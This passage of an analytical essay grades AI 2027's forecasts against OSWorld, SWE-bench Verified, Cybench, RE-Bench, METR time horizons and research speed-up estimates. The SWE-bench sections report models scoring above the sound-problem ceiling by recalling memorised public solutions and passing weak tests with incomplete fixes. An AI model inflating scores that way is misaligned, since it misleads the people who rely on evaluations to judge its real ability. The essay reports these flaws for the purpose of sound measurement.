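CoACT-1 and Agent S3 also differ from Operator, which is a single model. They are scaffolds, meaning software that gives one or more models tools and manages their work. A scaffold can greatly raise a model's score. On the verified leaderboard, OpenAI's o3 scored 23.0% by itself and 56.0% inside an earlier version of Simular's scaffold, both with a limit of 100 steps. Scores also depend on the step limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with a limit of 15 steps and 62.9% with a limit of 100.

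Among single models without extra tools, Claude Sonnet 4 had the best verified score at the end of August, 43.9%. That was only 22% of the way from Operator's 38% to the forecast 65%. No such model passed 65% on the leaderboard until Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March 2026, though the leaderboard date is probably late. Epoch AI first gave the best score of 2025 as 66.3%, which matches Anthropic's own result for Opus 4.5 in November, and later corrected it to 72.6%.

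About 0.8 seems the fairest grade, because AI 2027's forecast was about agents and a model in a scaffold is an agent. But much of the summer's progress came from better scaffolds and repeated attempts, and a customer using an ordinary product would not have seen all of it.

### What the revision of OSWorld changed

The OSWorld team revised the benchmark in July 2025, so the starting score of 38% and the August score of 60.8% come from different versions. This hardly affects the result. Operator scored 31.3% on the new version, so by August agents had gained 29.5 of the 33.7 points needed to reach the target, or 88%. The share is 86% if measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 35.8% on the new version.

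These figures still depend on 65% meaning the same thing on both versions, which nobody can check exactly. Repairing a broken task can raise a score even if no agent has improved, and the team has kept repairing tasks. According to Epoch AI, it changed another 10% of the instructions after July. About 10% of the tasks also depend on live websites. One task is to find the cheapest hotel in New York for the following weekend, and its checking script relies on particular elements of the TripAdvisor page, so a redesign of the site would make the task unsolvable.

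About 10% of the OSWorld tasks have serious errors, which Epoch AI considers normal for a benchmark. For example, one task asks the agent to zoom out of a spreadsheet a little, but the checking script accepts any smaller size, even one too small to read. Other instructions are merely vague, and Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether "align the first textbox" referred to the box or the text inside it.

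OSWorld also tests graphical desktop use less than its reputation suggests. Agents can complete about 15% of the tasks entirely in a terminal, and in another 30% they can replace much of the clicking with Python scripts. This seems a weak objection to AI 2027's forecast, since someone who wants their monthly expenses added up doesn't care whether the agent clicks on the cells or runs a script. But these alternatives to clicking do help explain why systems that could run code did so well.

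### SWE-bench Verified at the deadline

Each SWE-bench problem comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects. Hidden tests check the model's change to the code. Some of these tests failed on the old code and should now pass, and the rest passed before and should still pass. The model gets credit for a problem only if every test passes.

The AI Futures Project counts Claude Opus 4.1's 74.5% as the mid-2025 result. The share of the forecast gain is then

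(74.5 − 72) / (85 − 72) = 2.5 / 13 = 0.19.

If the scenario's score rose steadily from 72% to 85% over the 150 days, it would have passed 74.5% on day 29, in early May. By this measure, agents took five months to make the progress AI 2027 expected in one. Even with GPT-5's slightly higher score of 74.9%, agents made only 22% of the predicted gain. If mid-2025 means the end of June, they gained about 1 of the 13 points, or 8%.

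By the end of the year the best score was 80.9%, so agents had gained 8.9 of the 13 points, or 68%. This took 272 days, while a steady rise in the scenario would have reached that score on day 103. Progress over the whole period was therefore 0.38 times as fast as in the scenario (103/272), twice the figure for August.

Measuring the delay gives a similar result. When OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 February, the best score was still 80.9%. AI Benchmark Ticker's *Progress across reasoning, coding, science, and job displacement* lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 87.6% on 16 April and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9%. If agents first passed 85% on 16 April, they took 378 days, a pace of 150/378, or 0.40. If they passed it the day after OpenAI's post, the pace was 0.46.

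| Measure | Pace relative to AI 2027 |
|---|---|
| Share of the gain by 31 August 2025 | 0.19 |
| Progress by 31 December 2025 | 0.38 |
| Time taken to reach 85% | 0.40 to 0.46 |

The August figure is so low because scores rose in jumps, and the deadline fell in a flat stretch before one of them. About 0.4 seems a better estimate of the pace. The delay also doesn't depend on the starting score, which is the most doubtful number in the calculation. But a grader can't measure the delay until agents reach the target, and the date they reach it partly depends on when companies chose to release their models.

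The AI Futures Project could have used the delay only to set an upper limit on the pace, because it published its grading on 12 February 2026, before any model had reached 85%. Its post reports the starting score, the target and the 74.5% result, which are the numbers needed to calculate the share of the gain, but it gives no formula and no separate pace for SWE-bench. A grade based on those three numbers would be 0.19.

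### Starting scores and repeated attempts

The grading's starting score of 72% probably comes from o3, which Epoch AI lists at 71.7%. OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024 but had not yet released it when AI 2027 came out. The grading therefore appears to compare an unreleased model at the start with a released one at the deadline, which makes progress look slower. Other defensible choices give much better grades.

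| Starting score | Best score by 31 August | Share of the forecast gain |
|---|---|---|
| 72%, the authors' figure | 74.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 19% |
| 65%, top of the public leaderboard | 74.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 48% |
| 70.3%, several attempts (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 80.2%, several attempts (Claude Sonnet 4) | 67% |

The figures in the last row are comparable because Anthropic's scoring system picked the answer in both cases. OpenAI's coding model codex-1 scored even higher, about 84%, when a problem counted as solved if any of eight attempts solved it. That rule is more generous because a user would have to know which of the eight attempts to keep.

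*Checking in on AI-2027* accepted scores from repeated attempts and put Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 82% on 29 September, three points below the 85% target and a month late. One commenter replied that even by this measure, progress was at least a third slower than forecast, at about 2 points a month instead of 3, and that the best such score had risen only 1.8 points since May. At that slower rate, agents would need nearly seven more months to reach 85%, until late April 2026. Opus 4.7 arrived in mid-April. The match is partly luck, because the extrapolation used scores from repeated attempts and Opus 4.7's score appears to be from a single attempt, but "late by weeks" was clearly too optimistic for SWE-bench.

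Scaffolds also affect SWE-bench scores. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 problems and substantially upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Its scores from before and after the upgrade are therefore hard to compare with each other, and neither set is quite comparable with a developer's own result.

### Whether 85% was a fair target

OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove the faulty problems from an older benchmark. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and asked other developers to do the same.

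One reason was that many of the remaining tests were still wrong. OpenAI audited 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault was a test that demanded a particular implementation. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Other tests check for things the issue never requested, as in a problem that describes one bug in a mathematics library but has tests for three.

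OpenAI considers these problems extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable person or model. There are about 82 of these faulty problems, which leaves 418 sound ones, or 83.6% of the benchmark. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would have missed AI 2027's target of 85%.

Epoch AI is less pessimistic. It cites analyses that put the error rate between 5% and 10%, which would allow scores of at least 90%, and doubts that faulty problems held scores near 80%. Between them, the many models it had run by early 2026 had solved 87% of the problems. But the forecast was demanding, since a single agent would have had to solve nearly as many problems as all those models combined.

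OpenAI's other complaint makes it hard to tell whether the later scores of 87.6% and 93.9% support Epoch AI's view. The problems and their solutions are public, and companies train their models on public code, so a model can score above the apparent ceiling by remembering the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies for up to 15 turns about each problem, and all three could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one fix, including the line numbers, when given only the problem's identification code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Its reasoning on one of them included a recollection of which version of the software had introduced a parameter that the tests required but the issue did not clearly request.

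So 85% was close to the limit of what the benchmark could measure, and probably too high for a forecast meant to track real ability. But the benchmark's flaws don't explain the miss in August. At 74.5%, Opus 4.1 had solved about 373 problems, which left at least 45 sound ones unsolved even by OpenAI's count. If the forecast had been 83.6%, the ceiling implied by that count, agents would still have made only 2.5 of the 11.6 points of predicted progress, or 22%. Contamination raises scores, so if anything it makes the miss look worse. The flaws better explain the winter, when the best score stayed at 80.9% for three months.

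Like AI 2027, respondents to a forecasting survey overestimated the year-end SWE-bench score. Epoch AI thinks forecasters shouldn't conclude much from that error, because they had sound reasons to expect rapid progress on the benchmark. That seems right for SWE-bench alone. It would be a poor excuse if the other measures had lagged as much, but OSWorld didn't.

### The targets for early 2026

The scenario's chapter on early 2026 has three more benchmark forecasts, for a model called Agent-1: 80% on OSWorld, 85% on Cybench and 1.3 on RE-Bench. If "early 2026" also means the end of the period, these were due by the end of April 2026.

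Agents were five weeks behind the scenario on OSWorld in October, but by spring they had caught up and reached the target on time. Holo3, a specialized model from H Company, scored 80.4% on 20 April. That score was the average of two runs that differed by about two points, so another pair of runs might have just missed the target. About a month later, Pointer's agent scored 83.6%.

AI 2027 gives two scores for a skilled non-expert human on this benchmark. For mid-2025 it uses 70%, but for early 2026 it describes 80% as "equivalent to a skilled but non-expert human", without explaining the change. The benchmark's own human result of about 72% supports the lower figure. By that figure, agents had reached human level in December 2025, four months before the scenario's date, while by the higher one they reached it in April 2026, as forecast. The choice of figure doesn't affect the grade for either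 score, but it does affect whether AI 2027 was right about when agents would match people at these tasks.

Cybench is a set of problems from professional hacking competitions, in which the solver has to find and exploit a weakness in a program. AI 2027 described 85% as the level of a top professional team on tasks that take such teams four hours. According to Epoch AI, the best score was 35% when the survey opened, around the end of 2024, and 82% at the end of 2025. Agents had gained about 4 points a month and needed 3 more to reach 85%, so they very probably passed it early in 2026.

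RE-Bench, from the evaluation organization METR, has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, such as making a piece of code run faster on a graphics chip. On each problem, the agent's starting code scores 0 and a reference solution by human experts scores 1. The benchmark score is the average across the problems. AI 2027 treated a score of 1.3 as matching the performance of top experts given eight hours. The best score rose from 0.61 at the end of 2024 to 1.13 at the end of 2025. At that rate, it would reach 1.3 in another four months, just at the deadline.

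This is only an extrapolation, and the 1.13 is itself uncertain. It comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems. Epoch AI estimates that the problems' maximum scores range from 1.25 to 2.53, so leaving two out could move the average in either direction. Epoch AI adds that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better if tested. The forecast was probably about right, but the evidence is much weaker than for OSWorld.

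### Where the scores stand in late 2026

Scores on both original benchmarks now have little room to rise. On OSWorld-Verified, Yutori lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and an agent from the company Intelligence Indeed at 90.2%, both from the summer of 2026. If about 10% of the tasks are still broken, 90.2% is close to the highest score an agent can get honestly. On SWE-bench Verified, gentic.news (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 88.6% in June, below Mythos Preview's 93.9%.

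OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of coding problems, as a replacement. Scores on its public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported that about 30% of those problems were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. Only about 70% of the problems were sound, so a score of 80.3% must include some broken ones. Models can pass some of these because the tests are so weak that they accept an incomplete fix.

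The laboratory that made OSWorld has released a harder successor. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* describes 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes for the original. Claude Opus 5 scores 83.4% on OSWorld-Verified, but according to Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* it fully completes only 44% of the new tasks. It meets 78% of the checkpoints on average, so unlike the office agents of 2025, it usually gets most of the way through a task before it fails.

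## Checking coding time horizons against the scenario's two curves

Agents are now close to the maximum scores on OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified. Time horizons, which measure how long a task an AI can handle, have no built-in maximum, and AI 2027 relied heavily on them to forecast when AI would automate coding. The AI Futures Project reported that, by this measure, AI progressed in 2025 at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the project's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve published with the scenario.

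### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt self-contained tasks that a program can score, and it takes the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people have about five years of relevant experience on average. Where METR lacks reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own test runs. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task.

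For each model, METR fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. It can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *b* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is *h*. The 80% time horizon, which AI 2027 used, is the shorter length at which the curve passes through 80%, or *h* / 4^(1/*b*).

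The discussion thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists GPT-5's 50% horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon as 25 minutes. Those two points imply that *b* is about 0.8, and on the same curve GPT-5 has a 39% chance of completing a four-hour task.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are how long the task takes people, and agents usually finish several times faster. An AI's chance of success is about 50% across two-hour tasks as a group, but it varies from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are new to each task, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work by a new hire than by someone who knows the project.

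### Why the scenario's timelines model used it

In AI 2027, OpenBrain has a Superhuman Coder by March 2027, meaning an AI that does the best human coder's job in AI research, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. A score on a set of small bug fixes gives little idea of when that will happen. With time horizons, a forecaster can guess how long a task a Superhuman Coder would have to handle, then extend the trend to estimate when AIs will reach that length. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

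The simpler of the project's two timelines models did this. It started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and used a median doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland thought a Superhuman Coder would need a horizon of about ten years of human work, while his fellow forecaster Nikola Jurkovic thought a month and a half would be enough.

The answer depends on whether the doubling time stays the same. If it does, growth is exponential. The model gave 45% weight to faster, superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes *r* times as long as the last, *n* doublings take *T*(1 − *r*^*n*)/(1 − *r*) months. With *T* = 4.5 and *r* = 0.9, the two kinds of growth compare as follows.

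| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Time if each doubling takes 4.5 months | Time if each takes 10% less than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

With exponential growth, Lifland's stricter requirement delays the Superhuman Coder by more than two years, but with superexponential growth it costs only about eight months. (The full model then sped everything up further, to allow for AI helping with AI research.)

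The project's main argument for superexponential growth is that an AI better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so the doubling time must shrink at some point if such an AI is built. Lifland also argues that extending the horizon from 1,000 years to 2,000 should be easier than extending it from one minute to two, because long tasks depend mostly on general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, that carry over between them.

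Neither argument shows when doubling times start to shrink. Lifland guesses that this happens at time horizons somewhere between weeks and months, far longer than any task AI could do in 2025. The first two doublings together take 9 months on the exponential curve and about 8.6 on the superexponential one, so the 2025 results could not have distinguished between them.

### The error in the published graph

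AI 2027's website illustrated the March 2027 date with a graph of 80% time horizons. A dotted curve extended beyond the existing models to tasks that take people years. According to the caption, each doubling was 15% easier than the last.

Lifland had meant to plot one of the timelines model's own trajectories but ran out of time, so the team drew this simplified curve instead. They used 15% rather than the model's 10% as a crude allowance for AI speeding up research.

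The code for that curve also contained a mistake, which the team found only late in 2025. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, from December, explains that the code applied the 15% to each doubling of the logarithm of the horizon instead of each doubling of the horizon itself. Doubling a logarithm squares the number. Measured in seconds, a 15-minute horizon is 900, which squares to 810,000 seconds, or 225 hours, so one such step contains almost ten real doublings. The faulty curve rose much faster during 2025 than the model's typical trajectories but ended up in about the same place at the start of 2027.

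Just after publication, OpenAI's newest models landed on the curve. Alexander and Kokotajlo both pointed this out, though Kokotajlo added that it was "way too early to call". By August the fit looked worse. One commenter in tdo's thread read the curve as predicting a four-hour horizon by the end of 2025 and called GPT-5's 25 minutes strong evidence against it. The commenter argued that no model was likely to have eight times GPT-5's horizon that year, and none did.

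### How one measurement gives two grades

To find a better comparison, the project took the simulations in which its April model reaches a Superhuman Coder in March 2027. It picked the one closest overall to the others and called it the central trajectory.

The project's post gives the two multipliers without the dates used to calculate them, but they can be worked out roughly. The end of 2025 was 272 days after AI 2027 was published. The best 80% horizon then was probably a little under an hour, since METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early February 2026, was 63 minutes.

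| Curve | Day it reaches the measured horizon | Its horizon at the end of 2025 | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Day 180 (30 September 2025) | 4 hours | 180/272 = 0.66 |
| Central trajectory | Day 283 (11 January 2026) | Slightly below the measured one | 283/272 = 1.04 |

The model's settings support the second row. A 15-minute time horizon that doubles every 4.5 months reaches one hour after two doublings, at the turn of the year. The published curve had reached one hour by about the end of September and then had to quadruple in three months.

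Both multipliers are less exact than they look. METR changed its tasks in January 2026, which raised GPT-5's 50% horizon by 55%. On a curve that doubles every 4.5 months, that increase equals almost three months of progress, or about a third of the period the project was grading. The project adjusted for the change, but any adjustment is approximate.

The doubling time also depends on the starting date. Going from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 minutes to GPT-5's 26 (the project's figure) implies about 7 months if counted from Sonnet's release in February, but 5.3 months if counted from 1 April, when the model starts. The project's reply gives the second figure as about 4 months, apparently from counting 3.2 months between 1 April and 7 August instead of 4.2.

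### Which curve a grader should use

The argument for using the central trajectory is that it reflects what the forecasters' model implied. The model was public in April 2025, and the rule for choosing the trajectory is mechanical, so nobody fitted it to the year's results. The error also didn't help the forecasters at first. With the correct curve, the spring 2025 models would have been ahead of the forecast instead of level with it, and the AI Futures Project argues that it understated its case.

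Still, 0.66 seems the fairer grade for the scenario. The published curve was the forecast readers saw, and its authors cited it as evidence when new models matched it. An error in that curve is an error in the forecast, even if the spreadsheet behind it was right. The project also settled on the replacement curve when most of the year's results were in.

The 1.04 is more useful for judging whether a Superhuman Coder in March 2027 was still possible, but even there it is weak evidence, because most of the growth in the central trajectory comes after 2025. The trajectory reaches a horizon of about three work weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Getting there from one hour takes almost seven doublings in twelve months, or one every seven or eight weeks. In 2025, AI kept up with the slower part of the trajectory with about two doublings in nine months.

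### titotal's critique and the authors' reply

In June 2025, months before the team found the mistake with the logarithm, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the timelines model. Titotal pointed out that the graph was not the model's output, but mainly criticized the model itself.

titotal objected most strongly to the superexponential curve. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and a 10% reduction each time, all the doublings together take 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, however many there are. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months regardless of where it starts. One Reddit user set the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds, and the model's most likely date for a Superhuman Coder was still the middle of 2026.

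The authors replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the ease of doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. This reasonably answers the nanosecond example, but it makes the forecast depend heavily on the doubling time in early 2025, the least certain part of the trend. METR's data showed a doubling time of about 7 months over the long run and about 4 months for the most recent models.

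titotal also ran the model backward to see whether it fit the past. The superexponential version fit METR's earlier measurements badly. It also implied that AI assistance had made research slower in 2022 than it would have been with no AI at all, although the forecasters themselves thought that AI had helped a little.

This turned out to be a bug. The code assumed that AI's effect on research speed would rise from 1.1 times to 8.5 times, and it used the geometric mean of the two, 3.06, as the halfway value. Lifland had intended to take the geometric mean of only the parts above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87. The bug made the model speed up research far too early. With it fixed, the superexponential version fits the past much better, though the authors admit that the improved fit was partly luck, since they had not run the test before publishing.

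Some of the disagreement was about whether such a model is worth having. titotal showed that six different curves could plausibly fit the data, predicting superhuman coding anywhere from under a year away to never, and concluded that people should not base life decisions on any of them. AI 2027's authors liked the demonstration but argued that people have to make decisions that depend on when AGI arrives, and that intuition plus a flawed model is better than intuition alone. They also now think they should have given superexponential growth more than 45% weight.

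The project paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. Fixing the research-speed bug delayed the model's median date for a Superhuman Coder by nine months. With Lifland's settings, all the corrections together, including a few of the authors' own, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of a Superhuman Coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. These are large changes, though the authors maintain that the model was not "bad", and a 30% chance is still far from negligible.

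The bug also affects the grade of 1.04, because the central trajectory comes from the uncorrected model. Without the excessive help from AI midway through the simulation, growth would probably need to be faster from the start to still reach a Superhuman Coder in March 2027. Actual progress would then look slower by comparison.

### What METR has measured since

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The change made progress look faster. Time horizon estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two early versions of GPT-4 and rose for recent models, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131.

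| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The result for Opus 4.6 surprised even people who follow these measurements closely. In January, Cotra had predicted that the best 50% horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, and within weeks Opus 4.6 measured about 12 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra 2026). Cotra, who now works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally. The interval around the estimate spans 3.6 doublings, or 16 months of progress at 4.5 months per doubling, so a single such measurement can hardly show whether AI is ahead of a forecast or behind it.

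The interval is wide because METR has too few tasks that the best models fail. To locate the 50% point, it needs many tasks on either side, but only 31 took eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those. Small choices in the analysis therefore began to affect the estimates. METR (2026) described a mistake in its regularization, a setting that restrains the fitted curves. Fixing it lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6 had been 14.5 hours. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

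In an outside analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This error should mostly cancel out when grading AI 2027, because the 15-minute starting point would be wrong in the same way.

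*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that, for AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder than tasks that take 2 minutes, while difficulty rises steadily above 30 minutes. So doubling the time horizon from 15 minutes to 30, the first of the two doublings in 2025, was probably easier than doubling it from 30 to 60. AI 2027 treats doublings as comparable steps in both of its curves, but they aren't comparable at these lengths.

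In November 2026 METR published new measurements using much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. That is about a tenfold increase a year. *METR Time Horizons* gave the same rate early in the year and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, but it apparently has not slowed yet.

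Tenfold growth is fast but well short of the central trajectory. If the 80% horizon was about an hour at the end of 2025 and grew tenfold in 2026, it would be about 10 hours at the end of the year, compared with 120 on that trajectory. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives a higher estimate of 26.7 hours for the best models in September, converted from an index of many benchmarks. Even from there, the horizon would have to double more than twice by the end of December to reach 120 hours. AI seems to have kept pace with the central trajectory in 2025 and fallen behind it in 2026, when the trajectory steepened.

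### Horizons on real work

Naam's larger complaint is that METR's tasks are too tidy. OpenAI and Google have begun to publish data on how their own staff use AI, which imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The 26.7 hours is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's.

These figures cast doubt on the step from a long horizon to a Superhuman Coder, but they don't change AI 2027's grade, because its curve was a forecast of METR's measure. They also depend on the conversion from another index, and some of the requests in the companies' data may have been impossible for anyone. METR itself found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and its November tests included some that depend on judgment. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains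 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Lifland set the required time horizon at ten years, partly because METR's tasks are easier than real work. Jurkovic set it at a month and a half, which allowed much less for this difference.

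## Checking how much AI sped up AI research

Longer time horizons matter in AI 2027 because agents that can do more of the coding should speed up AI research. Any such speed-up in 2025 is much harder to measure than a time horizon or a benchmark score. AI 2027's self-assessment put progress on this measure at about 0.17 times the forecast pace, well behind schedule. That grade reflects a revised view of early 2025 more than anything that happened later in the year.

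### What the multiplier measures

AI 2027 measures the speed-up with an AI R&D progress multiplier. At 1.5x, a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without AI. Algorithmic progress means better methods for turning computing power into capable AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues attributed about half of all AI progress to algorithmic progress and the other half to growth in computing power, which AI assistants don't speed up. A 1.5x multiplier therefore makes overall AI progress only about 1.25 times as fast.

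| Date in the scenario | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 1.13x |
| August 2025 | 1.21x |
| December 2025 | 1.30x |
| Early 2026 | 1.5x |
| End of 2026 | 1.9x |
| January 2027 | 3x |
| March 2027 | 4x |
| June 2027 | 10x |
| September 2027 | 50x |

The 2025 figures come from a panel beside the scenario's text, and one of the authors described such early numbers as rough best guesses. In a small survey, mostly from November 2024, AI researchers gave a median speedup of 1.2x, but the panel listed only 1.05x for December 2024. The author thought researchers tended to confuse doing their own work faster with making faster progress. Just after publication, a reader who thought the starting value was too low offered to bet that a repeat of the survey would give at least 1.33x, more than the panel's figure for December 2025. Three months later, the starting value looked too high.

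### Why the forecast depends on it

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates how long people would need to get from a Superhuman Coder to superintelligence without AI help or more computing power for training. Its median estimates are 4 years to a Superhuman AI Researcher, 19 more to an AI vastly better than the best human researcher, and 95 more to superintelligence, for a total of 118 years. These estimates are very uncertain, and the range for the last step runs from 2.4 years to a million. In the scenario, the same progress takes nine months of 2027, and nearly all of the difference comes from the multiplier.

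In 2025 AI's speed-up of research had little effect on overall AI progress, which would have been about 15% faster with a multiplier of 1.30x and 7 or 8% faster with half that speed-up. The 2025 figure matters as evidence of how soon AI will start to do most of the research. When the forecasters rebuilt their model at the end of the year, they put full automation of coding about three to five years later than before. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes a significant part of that delay to smaller expected speed-ups before full automation.

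### Why faster coding speeds up research by less

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks. Researchers spend four of them writing code and six waiting for experiments to run, discussing results and deciding what to try next. If AI doubles the speed of coding, the project takes eight weeks. The coding uplift is 2x, but research is only 1.25 times as fast. In general, if coding takes 40% of the time and AI makes it *s* times as fast, the research speed-up is

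1 / (0.6 + 0.4/*s*).

| Coding uplift | Research speed-up |
|---|---|
| 1.2x | 1.07x |
| 1.5x | 1.15x |
| 2x | 1.25x |
| 4x | 1.43x |
| Unlimited | 1.67x |

The 40% is an assumption, but it reproduces an example from the scenario's supplements. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) suggested that a 50% gain in researchers' productivity might speed up algorithmic progress by 15%, because experiments would still have to wait for computing power.

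By this formula, even instant coding could not produce the 1.9x research speedup that the scenario has at the end of 2026. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected more because they thought faster coding would change how researchers work. They estimated that a Superhuman Coder would make coding about 100 times as fast and research about 5 times as fast, though the scenario itself uses 4x. A company could temporarily give all its chips to its most valuable project, since the code for the next experiment would be ready as soon as the last one finished. They guessed that this would multiply research speed by 1.5 to 3. Smaller experiments and less waste from bugs would each multiply it by 1.2 to 2, and more elaborate experiments by 1.1 to 1.5. Identical AIs might share blind spots, which could reduce the speedup by up to 20%. Together these guesses give 5.8x, which they rounded down to 5x.

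If the division of time stayed fixed, coding would have to take up about 81% of a project to give a 5x speedup. So the forecast depends heavily on the reorganization, for which there was no direct evidence. The same kind of breakdown gave 417x for a Superhuman AI Researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected that as too high and used 25x instead, and they acknowledged that this was a reason to suspect the 5x too. For 2025, though, the simple formula is probably close enough, because coding was still too slow for a company to reorganize its research around it.

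### METR's trial of experienced developers

The best evidence on how AI affected coding speed in early 2025 is METR's randomized trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to open-source projects. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the programmers had worked on theirs for an average of five years.

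Each programmer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, then forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. METR simulated a coin flip for each task to decide whether to allow AI. When AI was allowed, programmers could use any tool they liked, or none, and they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

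Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts 38%.

Screen recordings help explain the slowdown. With AI, programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but they spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five: too much optimism about AI, the programmers' deep knowledge of their projects, the size of those projects, unreliable AI output, and unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked. An unfamiliar editor was not one of the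 five, and programmers who used an editor like their usual one were still 24% slower with AI.

The trial did not show that AI slows programmers down in general. Becker and colleagues thought AI could still greatly speed up work on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, and they expected better models to help even in the setting they had tested. AI agents could often write the core of a change to the projects in the trial, but left out documentation or tests that the maintainers required.

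Experimental code at AI companies is probably less polished than the code in these projects, so the 19% slowdown may be a poor guide to AI's effect at OpenAI or Anthropic. The programmers' misjudgment of their own speed is a bigger problem for grading AI 2027, because most other evidence on uplift consists of people's estimates of their own speedup. The programmers thought AI had cut their time to 80% of what it would have been, when it had raised it to 119%, so they were off by a factor of about 1.5.

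### METR's second experiment

METR began another experiment in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. It published the results the following February (METR, 2026). AI shortened tasks by 18% for the returning programmers (interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% for the new ones (15% shorter to 9% longer). Both intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect.

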